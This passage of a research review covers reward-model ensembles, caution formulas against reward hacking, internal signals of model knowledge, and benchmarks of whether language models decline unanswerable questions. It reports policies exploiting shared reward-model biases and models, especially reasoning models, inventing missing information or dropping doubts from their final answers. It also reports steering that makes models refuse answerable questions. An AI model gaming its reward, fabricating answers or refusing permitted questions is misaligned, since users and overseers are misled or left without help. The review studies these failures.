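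Some failures persisted even with the more varied ensembles. Policies trained to be factually consistent wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat policies overused stock answer formats. All the reward models in the ensemble favoured these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors, but if they share a bias, the policy converges on the one that suits the biased average.

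Afrin and Shihab, who proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all evaluators share, also give a formula for how much a group of them is worth. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce random error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.56 are worth only 1.5. Afrin and Shihab obtained about that number for a group of four real reward models. They had to measure errors against another learned judge, though, and that judge's own mistakes look exactly like errors the four have in common, so the true figure may be higher.

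In a further test, five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing by their average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using the evaluators individually. None of the more elaborate rules, including the worst-case and variance-penalised ones, clearly beat the plain mean. The test had only 120 problems, and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Choosing among 32 answers also optimises much less strongly against the evaluators than choosing among 12,500, where Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules helped.

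### Penalising unfamiliar answers with one reward model

Ensembles need extra memory and computation even when their members differ only in small add-ons, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid this overhead with a detector for best-of-n sampling that uses only one reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its predictions should be worse on unusual answers, so they subtract a weighted prediction error from the reward.

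The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards a program for reaching situations it predicts badly. It also resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but uses a trained network instead of the average and covariance.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on a Llama model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then had the same model write up to 512 answers to each question in three tests. The table shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

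| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the answer that looked most ordinary. Yu and colleagues infer that the reward model's scores had become misleading on these questions. The penalty also worked on these tests, even though the predictor was trained only on school mathematics.

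It is less clear what the predictor recognises, and some of the improvement may come from favouring familiar formatting, which goes with correct answers on these tests. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required line giving the final number. A short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. If the automatic marking also depends on the format, the reported results would overstate how well the method finds correct reasoning. An original proof in an unusual layout might well rank below a routine wrong answer.

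Larger predictors halved the error in predicting the reward model's activations but gave slightly lower accuracy with 512 answers, apparently because they also predicted unusual answers well, which made those answers harder to detect. Predicting a random network's output instead gave at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers, compared with 81.0% for predicting the activations.

### One formula for cautious rewards

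The mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores. An imaginary adversary may then shift this distribution towards low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The reward under the adversary's best choice is

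cautious reward = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β))

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives approximately the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

With β = 1, λ is 0.5, so the formula can be compared with the earlier examples. The answer with scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3 gets −1.42, and the one with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 gets 1.22. For the second answer, 1.22 is more sensible than the variance penalty's 0 because it is within the range of the members' scores. The variance penalty fails here because five scores with one outlier are nothing like a bell curve.

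The mathematics doesn't determine whether uncertainty should lower the reward. A similar derivation without an adversary turns both minus signs into plus signs, and the answer that one member rated highly then gets a reward of 4.42. The developer chooses caution out of concern about reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the β of the KL penalty in this formula too, which leaves one less setting to choose. They add that the two values need not be equal, and with the small penalties common in practice they probably shouldn't be. A β of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%, even if the members are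 independent.

Hahami and colleagues also describe reward models that produce the distribution without an ensemble. These models have a probability distribution over the weights of their last layer, which gives each answer a mean score and a variance in one pass. The variance is usually hᵀAh, where h is the list of activations entering that layer and A is a matrix estimated from the training data. It closely resembles the Mahalanobis distance and has the same main limitation, because it measures how unusual the activations are rather than whether the score is wrong. The paper contains no experiments, and its formula is only as good as the distribution a developer puts into it.

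A cautious ensemble can also be built from policies instead of reward models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each with a modified form of DPO. Leaving aside a correction for each policy, an answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it. If one policy gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, the lowest values are 0.2 and 0.3, which become 0.4 and 0.6 after rescaling.

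The lowest values here add up to 0.5, and they would add up to 1 if the policies agreed completely. Barla and colleagues draw an answer from one policy and accept it with a probability that depends on the others. Prompts on which the policies disagree take more attempts, so the number of attempts is a rough measure of disagreement. Barla and colleagues prove that the method resists over-optimisation for a finite set of prompts and answers, and they report better results than DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Each policy learns from only part of the data, which Coste and colleagues avoided because their reward models did worse with fewer comparisons.

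### Can caution backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that too much caution early in training makes reward hacking worse later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version further to raise its average score from three small reward models, and compared that score with the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

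The paper measures damage as the gap between the growth of the reward score and the growth of accuracy, added up over the periods when the gap was positive. The total was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.4. This gives a perfect rank correlation, but the evidence is weak because three values will fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

Other details also weaken the case. The gap was usually negative, meaning that accuracy grew faster than the reward score relative to their starting levels. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million, probably because measured accuracy started at zero and the formula divides by the starting value. The KL penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

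The mechanism proposed by Sahoo and colleagues is also poorly supported. They say that cautious training makes a policy's answers less varied, which makes the policy easier to lead astray. But the measured entropy was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and their proof shows that entropy rises with β, the opposite of what they set out to prove. Cautious training may still backfire, but this is largely untested.

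The study is still useful for choosing a detector because two measures of unfamiliarity gave opposite results. As β rose, the average distance between the activations for the policy's answers and the centre of the reward models' training data fell slightly, from about 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement among the three reward models grew from 1.80 to 2.09. A detector based on distance would have rated the answers from the most cautious of the three policies as the most familiar, while one based on disagreement would have rated them as the least familiar.

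## Evidence from inside the model about what it knows

Deciding when a model should answer requires a signal about what the model knows rather than about the text, because the familiarity of an input does not determine whether the answer is correct. If the model contains such a signal, software could read it even when the answer sounds certain.

### Predicting success before answering

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used two measures to look for evidence inside a model of what it knows. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability the model gives, before writing anything, that it will answer a question correctly. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and nearly all were base models. The researchers warned that some of their methods might work less well after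 preference training.

P(True) improved with model size on almost every task. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This difference was less pronounced in smaller models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, because an answer that appears twice among the five is more likely to be right than one that appears once. The gain was smaller for code and worked mathematics problems than for short answers.

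P(IK) requires training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of about 67%. They added a small output layer and trained the whole model to predict the target from the question alone. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out to them that, under this definition of knowledge, a model that picks numbers at random when asked for a composite number up to 100 appears to know the answer fairly well, because it is right about three times in four.

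The largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows its results on other kinds of question, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds listed.

| Kind of question | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
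| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was good at ranking arithmetic problems by whether the model would solve them, but its values were poorly calibrated. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by more than three quarters. The worst failure was on LAMBADA, where P(IK) was low for almost every passage and the Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored. When P(IK) was wrong on new tasks, it was usually too low. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, the wider training improved the ranking but made the model overconfident instead. Larger models generally kept more of their ranking ability on new tasks.

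P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%, although training had used only questions without added text. On mathematics problems, correct hints led to a higher P(IK) than incorrect ones, though the incorrect ones still partly misled the model.

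### Features that recognise names

P(IK) training changes the whole model, so it might create a signal that was not there before. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in models without this training. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, are active only for one recognisable concept.

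The researchers asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found a feature in the middle layers that was active almost only on known names of all four kinds, and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "LeBron James" activates the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men" activate the unknown-name feature. The unknown-name feature was also more active on songs released after the model's training data ended.

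Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names and changing its activations as it read them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. In one case, it declined a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, without the change but invented an answer with it. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction. These interventions were large, about twice the normal size of the activations, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

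The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal, and at least in these models it did not erase that signal.

The features also affect recall. Later layers retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for famous names, so a model that wrongly treats a name as unknown may fail to retrieve facts it has stored. The features' link to stated certainty was weaker. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased this tendency only slightly.

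A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separated right answers from wrong ones when an earlier Gemma chat model did answer. The best one was active on text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, and identified errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

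In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular word of a reply.

When the researchers had the model continue a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it wrote "pickleball", though it had no information about anyone of that name. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a player. The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, so the model declines to answer by default, a result Anthropic calls counter-intuitive. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball".

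The researchers tested this account by strengthening or weakening groups of features.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
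| A paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines instead of inventing an answer |

The Karpathy question shows how a familiar name can lead the model to make up an answer. Without any intervention, the model credited Karpathy with a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features although the model did not know a suitable paper, and this apparently suppressed its refusal. The model then produced a plausible guess. This kind of mechanism is likely to fail when a user asks about an obscure part of a famous person's life.

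The intervention in the Jordan case did not produce a refusal, which does not fit the simple account. The other interventions had to be very strong to work, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They tested only a few prompts, on a model that is now several generations old.

### Why models answer anyway

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and declining in ten chat models. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half the questions were unanswerable because they concerned unsolved problems or future events, or because the supplied text lacked the necessary information.

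Before the model writes its first token, it gives each possible token a raw score. In one study, the margin was the highest score among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest score among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, separating them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

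The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. To find the important components, the researchers gave each candidate an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They trained the gates twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to shut every gate, and kept the components whose gates resisted that pressure. They found a small group of components, typically about 5% of the model, rather than a single direction like Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature. Components that favour answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favour declining.

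Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of the declining components by a strength factor, where a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the models still answered.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 29.6% | 24.0% | 19.7% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 24.7% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
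| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 28.0% | 22.8% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 42.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |

Tripling the output cut these false answers by a third, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall error rate barely moved, from 30.8% to 30.6%, so the models declined more often without getting better at choosing which questions to decline.

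At extreme strengths, the benefit almost disappeared in eight of the ten models. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size between layers. If one component's output is a thousand times larger than usual, little except its direction remains after rescaling, so increasing it further makes almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the declining components can correct a decision but cannot guarantee a refusal by themselves.

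A simpler explanation may be that such a strong signal drowns out the question and the model produces nonsense. The study would usually count nonsense as an answer, because it treats every token outside a list of 17 as the start of one. The same rule might explain why strengthening the answering components to an extreme almost eliminated refusals.

In the two Gemma models, by contrast, false answers kept falling as the strength increased. Before strengthening, the Gemma models' margins on these questions were at least three times as large as those of the other models, which may be why moderate strengthening had so little effect. Rescaling explains why the effect levels off, but not why it levels off so much lower in Gemma.

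The labels "answering" and "declining" also simplify what the components do. Removing the answering components made the models switch from declining to answering on 32% of questions, and from answering to declining on only 3%. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question, so these components evidently help to tell them apart.

Training a small classifier on the components' separate contributions was more useful than strengthening the components. The classifier made the right choice on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%, and improved accuracy on two datasets it was not trained on. The components therefore carry information about answerability that the model partly loses when it adds their contributions.

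These results cover only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, and the labels are debatable. One question labelled unanswerable is whether simple tools and data sharing can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and the model's "yes" seems a reasonable reply.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model's ignorance may also show in its outputs when it answers the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, much as Nakkiran and colleagues later did. In the simplest version of the method, semantic entropy is the entropy of the proportions of answers in each group, so it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of seven, two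 and one gives 0.80, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The method is designed to detect arbitrary errors, where the answer depends on chance. For example, a model may name the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one sample and a similar-looking wrong one in the next.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for larger models.

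Farquhar and colleagues used chat models, so chat training had not removed the useful disagreement among samples. It could in principle remove it, if a reward made one arbitrary guess dominate the samples. The method misses misconceptions that a model repeats consistently, and it can raise false alarms. In one example, some samples gave the full date on which a television service launched and others gave only the year.

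In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.86 for the classifier that read the components. The task was to identify unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers, and a model can give the same unsupported answer ten times, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier evidence. The classifier had also trained on questions from the same datasets. Semantic entropy is probably the better choice when a developer has no labelled examples and enough computing power to generate ten answers per question, while a classifier needs much less computation to run on questions similar to its training data.

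### Self-knowledge or a reading of the question

Like stated confidence, a classifier trained on activations may rely on cues in the question, such as how famous the subject is or how hard the question looks.

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers per question and counted a fact as known if at least three quarters were right. For three of the models, they trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the answer. It separated known facts from those the model never got right with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone reached at most 0.58. Popularity alone, measured by page views, reached at most 0.60, so popularity by this measure does not explain the classifier's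 results.

The classifier had an easy task, because the test left out facts that a model got right only some of the time. Different models also lacked mostly the same facts. One model's list of unknown facts predicted another's with a precision of 76 to 99%, 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming the other model knew none of the facts. The classifier may therefore respond partly to how rarely a kind of fact appears in web text, which page views measure poorly.

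Comparing models is a better test of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model A got right. These differences suggest that a small part of the signal was specific to each model.

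*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own activations, and separately those of another model reading the same question, to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across whole tests, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide an advantage. On questions where they differed, predictions from a model's own activations were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also points to little self-knowledge, finding that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predicted each other's success from the question about as well as their own.

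Much of the signal these classifiers use therefore probably reflects difficulty that many models share. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that activations contain information about a problem's difficulty that uncertainty about the first token does not capture. A difficulty signal can still help a system decide when to decline to answer, but it will miss knowledge gaps specific to one model.

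*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that question features predicted success about as well as activations across different questions, but activations still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question. Difficulty cannot explain that second result, because it is the same for both answers. When the model had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, its activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. Looped models run the same layers repeatedly, so the result may not hold for ordinary language models.

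### Whether the signal follows the truth and the model uses it

Even a signal specific to one answer may reflect whether the model judges that answer to be right, which usually matches whether it is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two in four chat models with up to 14 billion parameters by collecting right answers that a model rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14. Lu then tested directions fitted to separate right from wrong answers in mathematics on film questions, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, even directions fitted without any information about the model's judgement tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

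A detector like this would miss errors that the model itself accepts. Lu selected cases of strong conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. More encouragingly, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that one classifier predicted the correct option from a model's activations, another predicted the option the model would choose, and the two sometimes disagreed. The activations can therefore contain usable information about the right answer when the model picks a wrong one, although a classifier trained on correct answers may have learned to do part of the task itself.

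A signal that a classifier can read from a model's activations may also have no effect on the model's behaviour. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), changing a model's activations shifted a classifier's estimate of difficulty but left the length of the model's reasoning unchanged, though a stronger change might have affected it. There is better evidence that the name features and the commit-abstain components affect behaviour, because changing them altered whether models answered.

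The language of a question can also affect whether a model expresses uncertainty about facts it does not know. Of the three models Aijaz and colleagues examined, Llama 3.1 8B had the clearest internal separation between known and unknown facts. It expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it did not know when asked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% in English.

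## Tests of whether models decline questions they cannot answer

A model may contain a signal of which questions it can answer correctly and still answer ones it should decline. Researchers therefore also test behaviour directly, by asking such questions and counting how often the model declines.

A model may be unable to answer a question because nobody knows the answer, because the question leaves out necessary information, or because the model never learned the answer. For example, nobody knows who will win the 2050 World Cup. A cook who asks how long to roast a chicken at 40 minutes per kilogram has left out the weight. The depth of a small Finnish lake is on record, but a given model may never have learned it. The model can recognise the World Cup question from its wording, but to notice the missing weight it has to work out what the calculation needs. The lake question is complete and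 has a known answer, so the model has to judge its own knowledge, or at least how obscure the lake is. A model can do well on one of these kinds of question and badly on the others.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions have no known answer, lack information, leave the user's intent unclear, contain a false premise, ask for an opinion, or concern facts that changed after the models' training. For mathematics and science, the researchers made unanswerable versions of ordinary problems by deleting everything before the final question.

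A reply counted as abstention if it admitted ignorance, gave clear caveats, asked for clarification or pointed out a false premise. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. The judge's instructions included the label for whether the tested model should abstain, which could have biased its verdicts towards that label and made the models look better than they were.

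The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall was almost perfect on a set of questions about future events and unsolved problems, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions without the patient's details. MediQ is multiple-choice, which may encourage models to guess.

Model size made almost no difference to recall. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 66%, 64% and 68%.

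Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 to see what each stage of training contributes. Tülu 3 is a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, and its developers released a copy after every stage. The table shows averages over the datasets, with accuracy measured on answerable questions.

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
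| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference training raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes, which counts against the idea that this training generally teaches models to answer everything. Some of Tülu's gains may come from its training data, which included examples from the same collection as one of the test datasets. Training made the models worse on questions with missing context, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions.

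RLVR lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points. This led Kirichenko and colleagues to look more closely at reasoning models, where the losses were much larger.

### Reasoning models that notice and answer anyway

Two reasoning models declined unanswerable questions less often than the chat models they were built from. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, was 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 43% for s1.1 against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, although both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. They often invented the missing information, and their final answers left out doubts that appeared in their reasoning.

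Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat or fell. OpenAI's o1 fits the pattern less well, because its average recall of 66% was close to GPT-4o's 69% and changing its reasoning effort had mixed effects.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the rewards used in training favour definite answers. Those rewards can't be the direct cause in DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which both learned to reason by imitating text from other models and not by reinforcement learning. They may have copied the habit of giving definite answers from a model that did acquire it through reinforcement learning.

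In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues made a similar comparison with six pairs of models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set that included school mathematics problems with one number removed. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop and decline if it was.

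Even with this warning, every reasoning model was worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones. Their instruction-tuned counterparts were better at declining overall, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the difference. This is likely, but released models can also differ in other parts of their training.

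The reasoning models usually mentioned that information was missing, first doing so within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on. Some supplied a value themselves, such as a typical number of students on a campus. On AbstentionBench, the 4-billion-parameter models declined 46% of questions that involved opinions or false premises, compared with 69% of the other unanswerable questions.

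Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the replies of 83 participants. All the reasoning models were worse than the participants at recognising unanswerable questions. The participants had some advantage, because they had to choose between buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before typing anything, while the models replied in free text.

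### Facts the model may not know

AbstentionBench contains few questions that are unanswerable only because a particular model lacks the fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests whether models decline when they lack a fact. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Each has one short answer, such as 24.8 million Btu per short ton for the heating value of coal coke. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

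A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and declining earns nothing. The two main results are

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answers wrongly, divided by the number it answers wrongly, answers only partly or declines.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
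|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 50% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 34 | 10% |

Model A's hallucination rate is five times Model B's, but its answers are slightly more reliable. It is wrong in 10 of the 90 answers it gives, or 11%, while Model B is wrong in 6 of 46, or 13%. If the penalty for an error were L points instead of 1, the models would score 80 − 10L and 40 − 6L, so A would stay ahead unless the penalty were more than ten times the credit for a right answer. The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, but a user also needs to know how often it lacks the answer.

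When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that larger models tended to know more but were not always more reliable. For example, Llama 3.1 405B beat versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less often.

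Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in the December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (best in 2025) | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (2025) | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
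| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best in 2026) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than the 2025 leader, Claude 4.1 Opus. Most of the improvement seems to come from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more often when it lacks the right answer. In those cases it still gives a wrong answer between 51% and 63% of the time, allowing for rounding, which is no lower than the 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

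However, the questions changed in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy to distinguish between models. This lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 happened despite a harder test. The two hallucination rates are not strictly comparable, though, because the questions a model misses on a harder test may be of a different kind. Memorisation of the published questions is unlikely to explain the rise, because when the revised test came out, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

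Other developers have made models that guess much less. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates in December 2026, at about 4%. At that rate, a model's net score is at most 4 points below its accuracy, because it declines almost all the questions it cannot answer correctly. Next came LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, which can store far fewer facts than the leading models hold, so a model can have a low rate with very little knowledge.

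### Facts newer than the model

It is usually hard to tell from outside whether a model knows a particular fact. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) addressed this problem in *DECLINECRAFT* by asking about the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding features. They wrote 300 questions about features that the game's wiki first documented after 31 March 2025, and 700 about older material. They let the models search only a copy of the wiki from before the cut-off, and checked whether any model could answer the newer questions from memory. In October 2026 they reported results for 27 models, including 13 that they ran with and without step-by-step thinking.

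One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Gemma 4 31B replied that the supplied text did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without the search, gave a made-up figure of 8 (the correct figure is 4). Qwen3 32B answered that no such item existed, so it would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention, because nothing supported Qwen's claim that the item does not exist. A similar denial could have counted as a success under AbstentionBench's broader definition, so the two tests measure somewhat different behaviour.

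Supplying five passages from the old wiki raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17% to 56%, even though the passages didn't contain the answer. Letting models request more passages lowered the rate to 46% and barely improved accuracy on answerable questions. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

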